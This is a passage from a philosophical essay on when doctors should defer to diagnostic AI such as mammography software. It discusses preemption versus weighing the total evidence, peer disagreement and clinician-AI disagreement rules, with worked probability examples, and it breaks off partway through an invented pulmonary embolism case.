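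This makes the argument over the word "authority" much less important. The method could go wrong at the final check. Bell thinks that the differences he lists, including the possibility of hacking, do not affect what makes an expert a good source. But a manufacturer can replace a program overnight and keep its name, whereas a doctor's skill usually changes slowly. Ten years of good results are therefore strong evidence about a doctor, but a program's results may come from a version the clinic no longer uses.

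### Trusting an output that nobody can explain

Durán and Jongsma's *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), which Lange cites, argues that trust in medical AI depends on the reliability of its outputs and does not necessarily require transparency. The argument extends reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People rely on their memories in this way without knowing how memory works. For an algorithm, the evidence of reliability includes tests against known results, checks on whether it stays accurate when conditions vary, and its record of success and failure in use. A radiologist who has this evidence can justifiably believe that an alert deserves attention, even though she cannot follow the computation behind it.

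Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, takes a similar position on AI in science, in reply to Koskinen. He argues that epistemic trust does not require full transparency, since patients seldom follow their doctors' reasoning either. But Lange points out that human experts, unlike machines, share a framework with their colleagues, who can partly reconstruct how they reached a conclusion. If a radiologist flags a scan, a colleague can ask what she saw, and may learn that she mistook an old scar for a mass. The colleague cannot question a classifier in this way. Being able to explain a classifier's outputs does not change its average reliability, but an explanation would give the colleague a chance to catch an error in a particular case.

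Durán and Jongsma accept that being justified in believing an output does not by itself justify acting on it. As with any prediction, the decision to act also depends on how the clinic weighs missed cancers against false alarms, and on what the woman wants. Jäger adds that the stakes can affect whether a source counts as an authority, because people whose lives depend on an answer choose their authorities more carefully. A system might be reliable enough to justify a second look at the images but not surgery.

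### How a layperson could tell

A system might be an authority even if its users cannot tell that it is. Goldman considered the human version of this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), where a layperson must choose between two experts who disagree. He identified five kinds of evidence she could use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge them, signs of interest or bias, and their track records. Bell applies agreement, bias and track record to the choice between two AI systems.

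Arguments are of limited use to someone who cannot assess them. She can notice which expert answers objections readily, but this tells her little about a chat model, which can answer fluently whether it is right or wrong. If *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* is correct, displaying the reasoning may raise her trust without improving accuracy. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, surveys the strategies people use with more familiar sources and concludes that chatbots present a new kind of challenge. The problem does not arise with an image classifier, which gives no arguments.

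Agreement between sources counts for more when they are independent. Two systems trained on the same scans may make the same mistakes, and a second answer from the same chat model adds even less support. Bell treats improper gaps in the training data as the counterpart of a human expert's prejudice. A layperson can rarely inspect that data, although she can ask who paid for a study.

Jäger reports checks, proposed by Thomas Grundmann, that need no knowledge of the field. A layperson can ask whether a supposed authority has contradicted itself, whether other authorities disagree and whether its claims have false implications elsewhere. Chat models sometimes visibly fail such checks. Lange cites Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), who found that language models' answers to multiple-choice questions varied with the order of the options. Any user can repeat that test on a current model. Such failures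 are harder to spot in a classifier that returns a single score. Lange also notes that AI systems do not show the hesitation or self-doubt that might alert someone to a human expert's mistake.

Most laypeople will therefore depend on appraisals by others, such as regulators, hospital specialists and the researchers who run trials. *Knowledge about skepticism* (2026) argues against Goldman that the criteria for choosing between experts extend our trust rather than replace it. The family doctor extends her trust in this way when she consults a trial to decide whether to trust the software, because she trusts the people who ran the trial. She may have good reason to trust them, but her knowledge that a machine is an authority then depends on her knowing which people are authorities.

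*Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) treats identifying experts and telling when they have authority as different tasks. The doctor may correctly judge that the software is good at reading mammograms and still not know whether it is an authority on the scan in front of her.

### What a test score shows about the next scan

Track records are the best evidence of authority for most systems, because outcomes eventually settle some of the questions they answer. A layperson cannot judge whether a shadow is a tumour, but she can understand the result of a biopsy. It is less clear exactly what a good record proves about a new case.

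Suppose that testers run a program on 10,000 screening scans, 100 of which show cancer. The program flags 80 of those 100 and also 495 of the 9,900 healthy scans. Its detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 71% to 87% because the test included only 100 cancers. A woman with a flagged scan has about a 14% chance of cancer, not 80%, because only 80 of the 575 flagged scans showed cancer. In a clinic for women with lumps, where one scan in ten might show cancer, her chance would be 64% at the same detection and false-alarm rates.

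The average can also conceal differences between groups of patients. Suppose that a radiologist read the same 100 cancers:

| | Cancers in the test | Found by the program | Found by the radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with dense breast tissue | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Other women | 80 | 72 | 48 |
| All women | 100 | 80 | 60 |

If the false-alarm rates are similar, the program looks like an authority on mammograms in general for this radiologist. But if the next patient has dense breast tissue, the record gives the radiologist no reason to treat it as one. The radiologist did slightly better than the program on such cancers, though with only 20 of them the difference could easily be chance. Testers could collect more cases, but the patient also has a particular age and medical history, and her clinic uses a particular X-ray machine. The more closely a group resembles her, the fewer past cases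 it contains, until she is the only member and there is no record. Somebody has to judge which differences matter, and that takes knowledge of both medicine and the software.

A program's score is also only as reliable as the answers testers check the program against. Lange cites Lebovitz and colleagues (2021), who criticise training and evaluating AI on experts' knowledge. If radiologists supplied the correct answers for a test, the score would measure how well the program agreed with them, and a program that found a cancer they had all missed would be marked wrong. Biopsies avoid this problem for the scans that lead to one. If everyone read a scan as normal, a missed cancer may be discovered only if the woman develops symptoms or a later screening finds it.

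Finally, a program's past record may not hold for new images, which may differ from the ones in the test, as they did when British services tried Google's system on live cases. A hospital can reduce this uncertainty by testing the program on the hospital's own old scans, for which it already knows many of the outcomes, and by repeating the test after each update. The radiologist would then know how the program performs on patients like hers, with her clinic's equipment. To rely on it for a particular scan, she would still have to assume that the scan doesn't differ in any important way from the ones the hospital tested.

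## Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them with the machine's

Suppose a hospital has tested its screening software on its own old scans and found it substantially better than one of its radiologists. The software is then an epistemic authority for her on scans of this kind. It flags a region where she saw an ordinary fold of tissue, and when she looks again she still sees a fold. Philosophers disagree about what she should do with that observation. Preemptionists think the software's verdict should replace her observation, so that her only reason for believing the scan is suspicious is that the software flagged it. Defenders of the total evidence view think she should weigh the verdict together with her observation and everything else she knows, even if the verdict carries far more weight.

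### From orders to beliefs

The philosopher Joseph Raz developed the idea of preemption to explain practical authority, the authority to direct what people do. Suppose a harbour master orders a ship to wait outside a foggy port. The captain has reasons to wait, such as the fog, and reasons to go in, such as a cargo of fruit. On Raz's account, the order replaces the captain's own reasons, because weighing them was the harbour master's job. If the order were just one more reason to wait, a valuable enough cargo could outweigh it. Raz holds that such an authority is normally justified when people are more likely to do what they already had reason to do by following its directives than by trying to work the matter out themselves.

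Linda Zagzebski extended this account to belief in a 2012 book. Her argument starts from self-trust, as she explains in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski, 2014). Nobody can check their own faculties without using them, so everyone has to trust them to some extent. It would be inconsistent to refuse similar trust to other people who use similar faculties just as carefully, and some of those people are more likely to reach the truth on a given subject. A person should treat someone as an authority if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to form a true belief by believing what the authority believes than by trying to figure it out herself. The authority's belief then gives her a reason that replaces her other reasons on the question. Zagzebski sees this as a form of self-government, since the person defers to pursue her own aim of reaching the truth.

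An authority of this kind does not have to tell anyone anything, because it is in the better position before it communicates anything. Zagzebski concludes that even inanimate objects such as GPS systems can be authoritative for her. She adds that authority between people is stronger because it involves trust between them.

Jäger points out that a person can replace a reason without ignoring it. The radiologist can still notice the fold and mention it to a colleague, but she must not count it for or against the software's verdict. If she had seen a mass where the software flagged one, she would have to set that observation aside too, and believe the scan suspicious only because the software flagged it.

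### The track-record argument

Raz defended preemption with the case of an investor who must decide whether to sell some shares, and whose adviser has a better record. If the investor always adopts the adviser's judgement, Raz writes, "my rate of mistakes declines and equals that of the authority". Applied to belief, the argument has four premises:

1. On questions of this kind, the authority is right more often than the person.
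2. If the person always adopts the authority's verdict, she will be right as often as the authority is.
3. If she mixes in her own view, she will sometimes reach a different verdict.
4. In those cases, the authority is more likely to be right than she is.

So mixing in her own view makes her less accurate, and she should let the authority's verdict replace it.

The first premise is true by definition, and the second follows from arithmetic. The third is true of anyone whose own view carries enough weight to affect the decision. The fourth is the weak point because it does not follow from the first. A radiologist who overruled the software at random would lower her accuracy. But if she overruled it only when she had unusually good evidence, she might be right in most of those cases even if she were less accurate than the software overall. The track record shows how the two compare on average,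 but the argument depends on how they compare in the cases where she would overrule the software.

Keren (2014), in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, accepts preemption but rejects this defence of it. An investor can only sell or keep the shares, but a believer can also suspend judgement. Suspending judgement means missing a possible truth, but it rules out a false belief. Someone who cares about both finding truth and avoiding error might therefore do better to suspend judgement in some disagreements than to follow the expert every time. Zagzebski replies that the authority can suspend judgement too, and that the person will still do best by following it when it does. She concedes that someone who hates falsehood more than they love truth may reasonably suspend judgement more often.

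Her reply works only if the authority can leave a case undecided, which excludes any program that sorts every scan into two classes. The German screening software meets this condition because it leaves some scans unclassified. The radiologist can suspend belief about whether the woman has cancer, but she must still accept or reject the alert.

### Why a better verdict might cancel one's own evidence

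A different argument for preemption relies on defeaters, which are information that removes or weakens the support a reason gives to a belief. Some defeaters are evidence for the opposite conclusion. Others, called undercutting defeaters, break the connection between the evidence and the conclusion. In an example from Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* (2021), Fred sees some widgets that look red, and then a trustworthy colleague tells him that a red light is shining on them. The widgets may still be red, but their appearance no longer gives him any reason to think so.

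Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority: Preemption Through Undercutting Defeat*, argue that an authority's belief affects a layperson's evidence in much the same way. It gives her a reason to adopt the belief and a reason to think that the belief results from a better evaluation of her evidence than she could manage, so she should stop relying on that evidence directly. They later called this source-sensitive defeat, because it discredits a source, in this case the layperson's own assessment, even though the evidence itself may be good. The fold of tissue might be an excellent reason for a better radiologist to call the scan normal.

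Grundmann develops the argument with a pupil, Sara, who learns that Einstein denied that any two events are either simultaneous or not. Her everyday experience suggests otherwise, but she can work out that Einstein had the same experience and knew better than she does how to interpret it. If she adds her experience to his judgement, she will end up at least slightly less confident than he is. Her lower confidence will probably be a mistake, because she will have counted the same evidence twice, used evidence that he knew to be irrelevant, or weighed the evidence badly.

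As Grundmann states, this holds only if the layperson has no reason to think that she has relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is judging on grounds from outside the field, or that the evidence allows more than one rational answer. Other preemptionists accept limits too. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, defends a restricted version on which people may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases.

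Even with these limits, the theory implies that a patient cannot reject a trusted doctor's advice just because it seems absurd, which many people find hard to accept. If the doctor prescribes 4,000 pills a day, the absurdity seems reason enough to refuse, and Zagzebski agrees that it is. Grundmann disagrees because a reason that has lost all its weight cannot count against the authority that removed it, just as the most vivid impression of redness cannot show that there is no red light. The patient needs independent grounds, such as the disagreement of other doctors. Grundmann thinks this is acceptable because true statements often seem absurd to people who lack the training to see why they are true. For example, if 12 metres were added to a rope that fits tightly around the equator, it would stand about 1.9 metres off the ground all the way round, though most people would guess that it hardly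 moves. On Grundmann's view, the region's strong resemblance to a fold gives the radiologist no reason to reject the alert, but a report that the software often misreads images from her clinic's new X-ray machine would.

Keren's own argument rests on trust. As Jäger describes it, someone who tells us something invites our trust, and trusting them means not taking precautions against them. A listener who still weighs her own reasons is taking a precaution, so she does not fully trust the speaker. Jäger replies that it may not be rational to trust anyone so completely, and that trust comes in degrees. The argument is weaker still for machines. Mammography software does not invite trust or offer an assurance, so a radiologist does not betray anyone by checking its alerts. The case for replacing one's own reasons with a machine's therefore depends on its reliability and on how it has used the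 evidence.

### Reasons the authority does not have

A layperson may know something relevant that an authority does not. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Joseph Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a long flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to take a different route at 5,500 feet, gave no reason and took off. Bocheński followed. But the instructor may never have considered Bocheński's reasons for the original plan, some of which may have been good.

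Constantin and Grundmann respond that some questions fall outside the authority's domain. An astronomer may predict that a comet will be visible to the naked eye tonight, but a layperson with good eyesight can check just as well. If she sees no comet, she may rely on her eyes, because the astronomer is no authority on what she can see. Jäger finds this odd, since the astronomer would lose her authority even if the layperson saw the comet as predicted. Grundmann's first condition offers a simpler answer, because the layperson has made an observation that the astronomer lacked, and preemption never applied to such evidence. But this reply gives up much of the original thesis, because it lets people keep any reason that they have grounds to think the authority did not consider.

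Lange thinks this objection and two others are stronger against AI. If an opaque system has an impressive record, people may assume that it has already taken their reasons into account. They might then defer to it more completely than to a human expert, whose fallibility is easier to detect.

He is probably right about chat models, which draw on a vast body of text that users cannot inspect. With narrow systems, it can be easier to tell what the authority has left out than it would be with a person. Bocheński could only guess what his instructor had considered, but a radiologist whose software takes only four X-ray images as input can be certain that its result does not take into account the lump the woman felt last week.

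### Authorities who do not deserve deference

Jennifer Lackey argues that preemption leaves people defenceless against bad authorities. Someone who grew up among white supremacists will probably choose authorities by the standards she learned there. She will sincerely judge that those authorities are more likely to be right than she is. If she then lets their word replace her own reasons, she gives up the doubts that might have led her to reject their views.

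Jäger reads this as a problem only for the subjective definition of authority. If an authority must really be in a better position, racist leaders are not authorities and nobody has a reason to preempt in their favour. He admits that this does not help people who pick the wrong authorities in practice. Grundmann would have them look for evidence from outside the field, such as disagreement among experts, but a thoroughly corrupt community may have no dissenting experts. The total evidence view does little better, because the same community supplied most of the person's other reasons, and weighing them all may lead her to the same conclusion.

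Lange's version of the problem concerns systems that influence what their users see, believe and engage with. A person can often notice a human authority's inconsistency or obvious bias, but may not notice what an algorithm has not shown her. The worry is serious for a chat model that someone consults on every subject, because the model may supply both a claim and the background beliefs she would use to judge it. It applies much less to mammography software. If the software misses a certain type of cancer, those cancers will eventually cause symptoms, regardless of what the software reports or how much the radiologist trusts it.

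### Verdicts without understanding

Jäger and Katherine Dormandy both object that preemption cuts people off from good reasons. Suppose the radiologist correctly sees a mass, and the software flags it too. She could explain her belief by pointing to the mass, but if she preempts, her belief rests only on the flag. Jäger argues in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* that a good authority should instead help people give their own considerations their proper place among the reasons for and against a view. Teachers usually want this, and would be disappointed by a pupil who copied the right answer and forgot why the wrong one had seemed attractive.

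A preemptionist can reply, as Grundmann does, that the radiologist still has her reasons, even though they no longer count in settling this question. She can believe on authority and still use her own reasons to understand the image, because believing and trying to understand are different activities. Zagzebski herself says that people cannot acquire moral understanding from an authority's testimony, although others can help them towards it. Some critics doubt that anyone can keep a good reason in mind without using it, and Zagzebski agrees that the psychology needs closer investigation.

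Lange argues that opaque systems make this loss worse, because a doctor who preempts, replacing her own reasons with the system's output, gets no reasons in return. In Germany, a radiologist who accepted an alert while still seeing nothing could tell the consensus conference little except where the box was. This matters because the conference has to decide whether to recall the woman. But the radiologist loses understanding rather than accuracy. Preemption is therefore a poor way to learn radiology, but it may still be the best way to judge a particular scan correctly.

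Jäger distinguishes critics who think preemption, in which an authority's verdict replaces a person's own reasons, is never appropriate from moderates like himself. Moderates accept it in some circumstances, such as when a layperson has no idea of the answer and knows the authority is highly reliable. Jäger counts Hauswald among those who reject it entirely. Hauswald also defends the idea of artificial authorities, so a person can accept that a machine is an authority without accepting preemption.

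### Mistrust of medical black boxes

Lange names Wolkenstein (2024) as one of the few to have applied this debate to AI. Wolkenstein suggests that patients and doctors who mistrust medical black boxes may be afraid of preemption. If accepting an algorithm's diagnosis meant letting it replace everything else they believed about the case, accepting it in a matter of life and death would seem irresponsible. But Wolkenstein argues that preemptionism is false and that nobody has to give up their own reasons to use the algorithm. So the mistrust is unjustified, at least to the extent that it comes from this fear.

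This leads to a puzzle, because the arguments against preemptionism are also reasons to stay wary. Wolkenstein's solution is a limited mistrust that depends on the situation. If a patient has no earlier opinion about her condition, she can accept the result of a properly validated algorithm. If the result agrees with an earlier opinion, it supports that opinion. If it conflicts with one, she and her doctor should weigh the two. The higher the stakes, the more evidence of reliability they should require. Something should also check the algorithm's results and performance, though this could be a second algorithm rather than a person.

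Wolkenstein does not claim evidence that fear of preemption causes the mistrust. Patients may simply want to understand a diagnosis before they act on it, and in that case no theory of deference will reassure them. The more useful part of the proposal is the distinction between agreement, conflict and having no prior view, since under preemption the patient should do the same thing in all three cases.

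### The total evidence view and Lange's rule

Lange wants a total evidence view for AI that keeps the system's reliability under review, allows users to withdraw their deference, and preserves their own grounds for belief. To meet these aims, he proposes a rule. A user deciding whether to believe something should withhold or revisit deference in any of four circumstances:

1. The question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated.
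2. There is evidence that the system is biased or makes recurring errors.
3. A comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise, the user defers.

The last clause makes the rule look much less like weighing. If none of the four exceptions applies, the user believes what the system's output indicates, which is what a preemptionist would advise. And a careful preemptionist would recognise the same exceptions:

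| Lange's exception | An example at the clinic | The preemptionist's reason for the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the validated domain | The woman has a type of implant that nobody has tested the software on | The software is not an authority on scans like this |
| Bias or recurring errors | An audit finds that it often mistakes old scars for masses | The audit is independent evidence against its authority |
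| A comparable authority disagrees | A second program, just as reliable, classes the scan as normal | Disagreement among authorities is evidence from outside the radiologist's own reading |
| Evidence the system lacked | A recent biopsy of the same spot found no cancer | The software never evaluated this evidence, so its verdict cannot replace it |

*Expert Authority and Its Assessment* gives preemptionists another reason to accept such exceptions, because it makes an expert's authority on a question depend on how well founded the expert's belief about that question is. A preemptionist could therefore treat each of the four exceptions as a sign that the software lacks authority on this scan, even if it is good in general.

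Lange's rule and preemption also give the same result for the scan with the fold. The radiologist has only the images that the software analysed, so her second look adds no evidence that the software lacked. She cannot count herself as a comparable authority either, since the hospital found her substantially less reliable. Under Lange's rule, she should therefore defer, although his total evidence view requires her to weigh the verdict together with her own reasons. If weighing could change what she believes only in the four exceptional cases, it would be hard to say how it differed from preemption with defeaters.

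The two views still differ, for example, on what the radiologist should do once an exception applies. Suppose the software has tagged a woman's scan as normal, but she has a lump that it could not have taken into account. On Grundmann's version, the radiologist should weigh the tag against the lump but leave out her own reading of the images, because the software has already evaluated them. On the total evidence view, she should include her own reading too, so if she also saw a faint shadow near the lump, it might tip the balance towards a recall.

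The two approaches can also lead to different levels of confidence. A preemptionist adopts the authority's degree of certainty along with its verdict. Someone who weighs the evidence may reach the same verdict with more or less certainty, which can affect what she does next.

Accounts also differ on what it means to treat something as an authority. Popowicz (2019), in *Epistemic Authority, Autonomy, and Humility*, argues that a person who uses an expert only as a reliable gauge of the truth treats the expert like a well-calibrated measuring device. In Popowicz's view, an authority guides how we reason, partly by replacing our beliefs about how good our reasons are. An experienced colleague could do this by teaching the radiologist that what she confidently reads as a fold is often a mass. A score or a box on an image cannot teach her that by itself, though a long series of alerts followed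 by biopsy results might.

### What the person's own view is worth

A numerical example shows what weighing adds. Suppose the clinic collects 1,000 difficult scans, half of which show cancer. The software reads 90% of them correctly and the radiologist 70%, and each is as accurate on healthy scans as on those that show cancer. Suppose their errors are independent, so that she is equally likely to misread a scan whether the software reads it correctly or not.

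The software classes a scan as cancer and she reads it as normal. The software's verdict multiplies the odds of cancer by 9, because it is nine times as likely to give that verdict if there is cancer as if there is not (90% against 10%). Her verdict multiplies them by 3/7, because she reads 30% of cancers and 70% of healthy scans as normal. Starting from even odds:

1 × 9 × 3/7 = 27/7, or about 3.9 to 1

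The software's answer therefore has about a 79% probability of being right. Counting the scans gives the same result. The software is right on 900 of them, and she contradicts it on 30% of those, or 270. It is wrong on 100, and she contradicts it on 70 of those. They disagree on 340 scans, and the software is right on 270 of them, or about 79%.

Under preemption, she would be 90% confident in the software's answer. That is too high for scans on which they disagree, where the software is right 79% of the time, and too low for those on which they agree, where it is right 95% of the time. But when they disagree, she would side with the software at either 79% or 90% confidence. The difference would matter only if she had to choose an action that required, say, 85% certainty, as surgery without a prior biopsy might.

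A family doctor who could only guess would gain nothing by weighing her own verdict with the software's. She would be right half the time, so her verdict would multiply the odds by 1 and leave the probability that the software is right at 90%. This is the situation in which moderate critics accept preemption.

Now suppose that the radiologist has much better evidence about one scan. A recent biopsy of the flagged region found only scar tissue, the software had no access to that result, and such evidence is right 95% of the time. If she uses the biopsy in place of her own reading, the odds of cancer are 9 × 5/95, or about 0.47 to 1. That is a probability of 32%, so cancer is now less likely than not, though the risk might still justify further tests. If the software's verdict had replaced all her reasons, she would still have believed that the chance of cancer was 90%. Lange's rule and Grundmann's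 version both avoid this mistake, because the software lacked the biopsy result.

Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz argue against Grundmann's approach in *Yet Another Argument Against Preemption*. They conclude that preemption is false once they add what they regard as reasonable assumptions about reliability to the formal set-up. The 79% figure illustrates how that can happen. If a less reliable person makes independent errors, her opinion still carries some information, and ignoring it leaves her with the wrong degree of confidence.

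### When both have used the same evidence

The multiplication works only if the radiologist's verdict adds something to the software's. It may not, because both of them read the same images. Suppose that the software has already extracted everything she can see, and that she departs from its verdict only through slips of her own, which are as common when it is right as when it is wrong. If she agrees with it on 75% of scans either way, she is still right 70% of the time and the software 90%. But their disagreements now mean something different:

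| Of 1,000 scans | Independent errors | Same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Software right, radiologist agrees | 630 | 675 |
| Software right, radiologist disagrees | 270 | 225 |
| Software wrong, radiologist agrees | 30 | 75 |
| Software wrong, radiologist disagrees | 70 | 25 |
| Share right when they agree | 95% | 90% |
| Share in which the software is right when they disagree | 79% | 90% |

In the last column, the software is right 90% of the time whether she agrees or not. Her view makes no difference once she knows its verdict, as Grundmann argues about Sara and Einstein. If she multiplied 9 by 3/7 anyway, she would be counting the same evidence twice, and her confidence in the software would be too low. If she made every mistake the software made, as well as some of her own, the software would be right whenever they disagreed.

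The table also helps with a dispute about agreement. Dormandy argues that an authority's belief together with one's own reason supports a conclusion better than the authority's belief alone. According to Jäger, she requires the two reasons to be consistent and logically independent, and neither may make the other less likely. Jäger similarly thinks a person may be able to add the two together without double counting, because the fact that an authority holds a belief partly for some reason is not the same as the reason itself. In the last column, the radiologist's reading and the software's verdict are distinct in this way and meet all of Dormandy's conditions, yet when they agree, the probability is still 90%. Her reading adds support only if it would give her more information once she knew the software's verdict.

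Most real cases probably lie between the two columns. The radiologist and the software work from the same images, but she may notice things it misses and may know the woman's history. Grundmann's argument fits best when the software has used all her evidence and used it better. The case for weighing gets stronger the more her evidence or errors differ from the software's. The clinic could find out where her case lies by counting, in old scans with known outcomes, how often the software was right when she disagreed with it.

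## What to do when the person and the machine disagree

A radiologist must accept or reject each alert from her software, even if her clinic has never counted how often the software was right in past disagreements. When it flags an abnormality where she sees an ordinary fold of tissue, she has to decide how much her own view should count. Philosophers have studied a simpler form of this problem, in which two people who are equally good at answering a question give different answers.

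### Equal weight between peers

In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen imagines five friends who agree to split a restaurant bill equally. Two of them work out the shares in their heads, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. The two are epistemic peers, meaning they are equally well informed and equally competent on the question. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident and treat the two answers as about equally likely, a position called the equal weight view.

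Adam Elga generalizes the view in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). He holds that when the two friends disagree, each should be as confident in her own answer as she would have been, before doing the sum, that she would be right if they disagreed. For peers, that is one half. She has to judge this from before the sum because otherwise she could use her own answer as evidence that her friend had slipped. After many unchecked disagreements, she could then conclude that she was much the better of the two, since by her own reckoning she had been right every time.

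Defenders of the rival steadfast view think a person may sometimes keep her belief when a peer disagrees. That seems right if the friend's answer is absurd, such as 450 dollars each when the whole bill is less than that. But the equal weight view can allow for this, because anyone would have expected in advance that a person who gave an impossible answer had made the mistake.

Elga's test also works when one party is more reliable than the other. In the example of the 1,000 difficult scans, where errors were independent, the radiologist was right in about 21% of her disagreements with the software, so she should be about 21% confident in her own reading when they disagree.

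### Whether a system can be a peer

Elga counts two people as peers on a question if they are equally likely to be mistaken when they disagree about it. A program can be a doctor's peer in this sense. Suppose a doctor and a program each sort the same 1,000 scans into cancer and no cancer, and each gets 850 right. For every scan that only the program gets right, there must be another that only the doctor gets right, or their totals would differ. Each is therefore right in half of their disagreements, however many there are.

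Kempt and Nagel (2022), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, deny that a diagnostic system can be a doctor's peer. They accept the equal weight view for doctors, who can settle a disagreement by exchanging reasons. A diagnostic system gives no reasons that a doctor can challenge, and it does not respond to hers. She could adjust its settings until it gave a result she found sensible, but then it would no longer be a check on her. Kempt and Nagel doubt that explanation tools such as LIME solve the problem. These tools can show which input features mattered most to a classification, but the doctor has to interpret those features with her own assumptions, so she supplies the reasons herself.

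The doctor can't ignore the output, since its purpose is to check her, but she has no way to argue with it either, so the burden of proof falls on her alone.

Kempt and Nagel compare a doctor who disagrees with a machine to one who consults a colleague with an excellent record. The colleague disagrees with her diagnosis but dies before they can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel think she should not be allowed to adopt his diagnosis, because he can no longer take responsibility for it. But his death doesn't make the diagnosis any less likely to be correct. If their records were equally good, then under the equal weight view she should still be only half confident in her own answer. The example shows that a disputed decision needs somebody who can answer for it, but not that an opinion loses its weight as evidence when nobody can question its source.

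A system can therefore be a peer in Elga's sense but not in Kempt and Nagel's. Elga's sense matters for how confident the radiologist should be that the scan shows cancer, while Kempt and Nagel's matters for what she can do about the disagreement. Discussion with a colleague might reveal which of them made a mistake, but an opaque classifier gives no reasons that she could discuss.

### Deferring and overruling

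*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) examines three rules for when a clinician and an AI system disagree: defer to the system, overrule it, or ask another doctor. The paper uses "disagreement" to mean that the system's output differs from what the clinician would do, not that the system holds an opinion.

Grote and Berens (2020) imagine that a dermatologist and an algorithm classify the same skin lesion differently and with similar confidence. They find it reasonable for the dermatologist to defer, because the algorithm has probably learnt from the opinions of several expert clinicians. This argument is strongest for a novice, who has much less experience than those clinicians, and weaker for a specialist who is as good as they are. Similar confidence also doesn't show that the two are equally reliable, since a program that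 reports 80% confidence may be right much less often than that. Grote and Berens themselves stress how hard it is to weigh an output without knowing how the algorithm produced it. Bjerring and Busch go further and hold that, as far as knowledge is concerned, a doctor ought to align her verdict with that of a superior system.

The overruling approach always allows the person to depart from the machine's output. Guidance from the World Health Organization and the American Medical Association supports this, as does Article 14 of the EU AI Act. But having the right to overrule doesn't help the person decide when to use it. Pozzi and colleagues complain that, under one international guideline, humans should be able to overrule predictions "when necessary", but users are left to decide when that is. They also point out that overruling can do harm. In 2015, a crash on the Smiler roller coaster at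 Alton Towers in England seriously injured five people after a human overruled a computerised safety system. They found little documentation of comparable cases in medicine, so it is unclear how common such harm is in hospitals.

Using the right to override can also burden the clinician. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid by ultrasound and judges a lump to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the output, the patient could receive unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document her decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. These extra tasks give a doctor in her position a reason to go along with the tool that is unrelated to whether the lump is cancer.

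Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, defend a doctor's "prerogative to be wrong" when she decides against a system, but only if she has reasons for rejecting its output, just as she would need reasons for dismissing a colleague's second opinion. They also foresee that doctors could avoid the conflict by looking at the output first and then forming a diagnosis that agrees with it. No disagreement would then appear in the records, and the right to overrule would make no difference.

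### Asking another doctor, and what agreement proves

Kempt and Nagel propose a rule of disagreement. If an autonomous diagnostic system contradicts the first diagnosis of the doctor in charge, another doctor must give a second opinion. If the system agrees, no further step is needed. The rule uses the machine to save work in easy cases and leaves hard ones to doctors, who can explain their reasoning to each other. In the German screening programme, it would have required a second opinion on each of the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected. Kempt and Nagel make an exception for places without enough doctors, where they think getting some diagnosis matters more than who is responsible for it.

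Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that agreement needs justifying as much as disagreement does. Two doctors may reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, or by coincidence, and they can find out whether they really agree only by comparing their reasons. Nobody can make that comparison with an opaque system. Jongsma and Sand therefore argue that if a conflict with the system calls for another doctor, agreement with it must call for one too. Every case would then need a further human opinion, and the system would make diagnosis slower instead of faster. They regard this as a considerable reason to reject the rule that a conflict calls for another doctor.

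Pozzi and colleagues are right that agreement can mislead. They cite Rosenbacke and colleagues (2025), who use "false confirmation" for cases in which a clinician and a system agree and are both wrong. This is dangerous because the clinician becomes more confident in her mistake. Disagreements still need more scrutiny than agreements. In the earlier example with independent errors, the radiologist and the software were both wrong in 30 of the 660 cases where they agreed, while one or the other was wrong in all 340 cases where they disagreed. A clinic that can get only 340 second opinions should use most of them on the disagreements. It could also check a random sample of the agreements to estimate how often false confirmation occurs, without needing a second doctor for every case.

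The rule of disagreement also works only if the doctor commits herself before she sees the output, as Kempt and Nagel intend.

Another reply to Kempt and Nagel discusses whether their rule leads to machine paternalism. It might do so by making some choices harder than others. Suppose a doctor and patient agree on a cautious plan, and the system recommends a more aggressive one. Under the rule, they can follow the system's recommendation at once but must wait for another doctor before following their own plan. Whatever aims the designers gave the system therefore become the default, even though the system forbids nothing. This is less of a concern for diagnosis, which the rule was written for, because a patient's wishes have no bearing on whether she has cancer.

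### A small clot and two cautious recommendations

Pozzi and colleagues test the three rules on an invented case about treatment. A 75-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The patient has chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut. A scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a clot lodged in an artery of the lung. Without treatment, up to 30% of people with an acute embolism die. The standard treatment is an anticoagulant, which thins the blood but can cause serious bleeding. Some studies suggest that a clot this small may not need treatment, particularly if the patient is likely to bleed, and clinical guidelines allow the doctor some discretion.

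The hospital uses PE-TER, an imaginary system that recommends treatments for embolisms. It has been in routine use for over five years and performs about as well as clinicians. PE-TER recommends a full dose of anticoagulants. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, would give no drugs and monitor the patient closely. The patient is stable and worried about taking anticoagulants after bad experiences with them.

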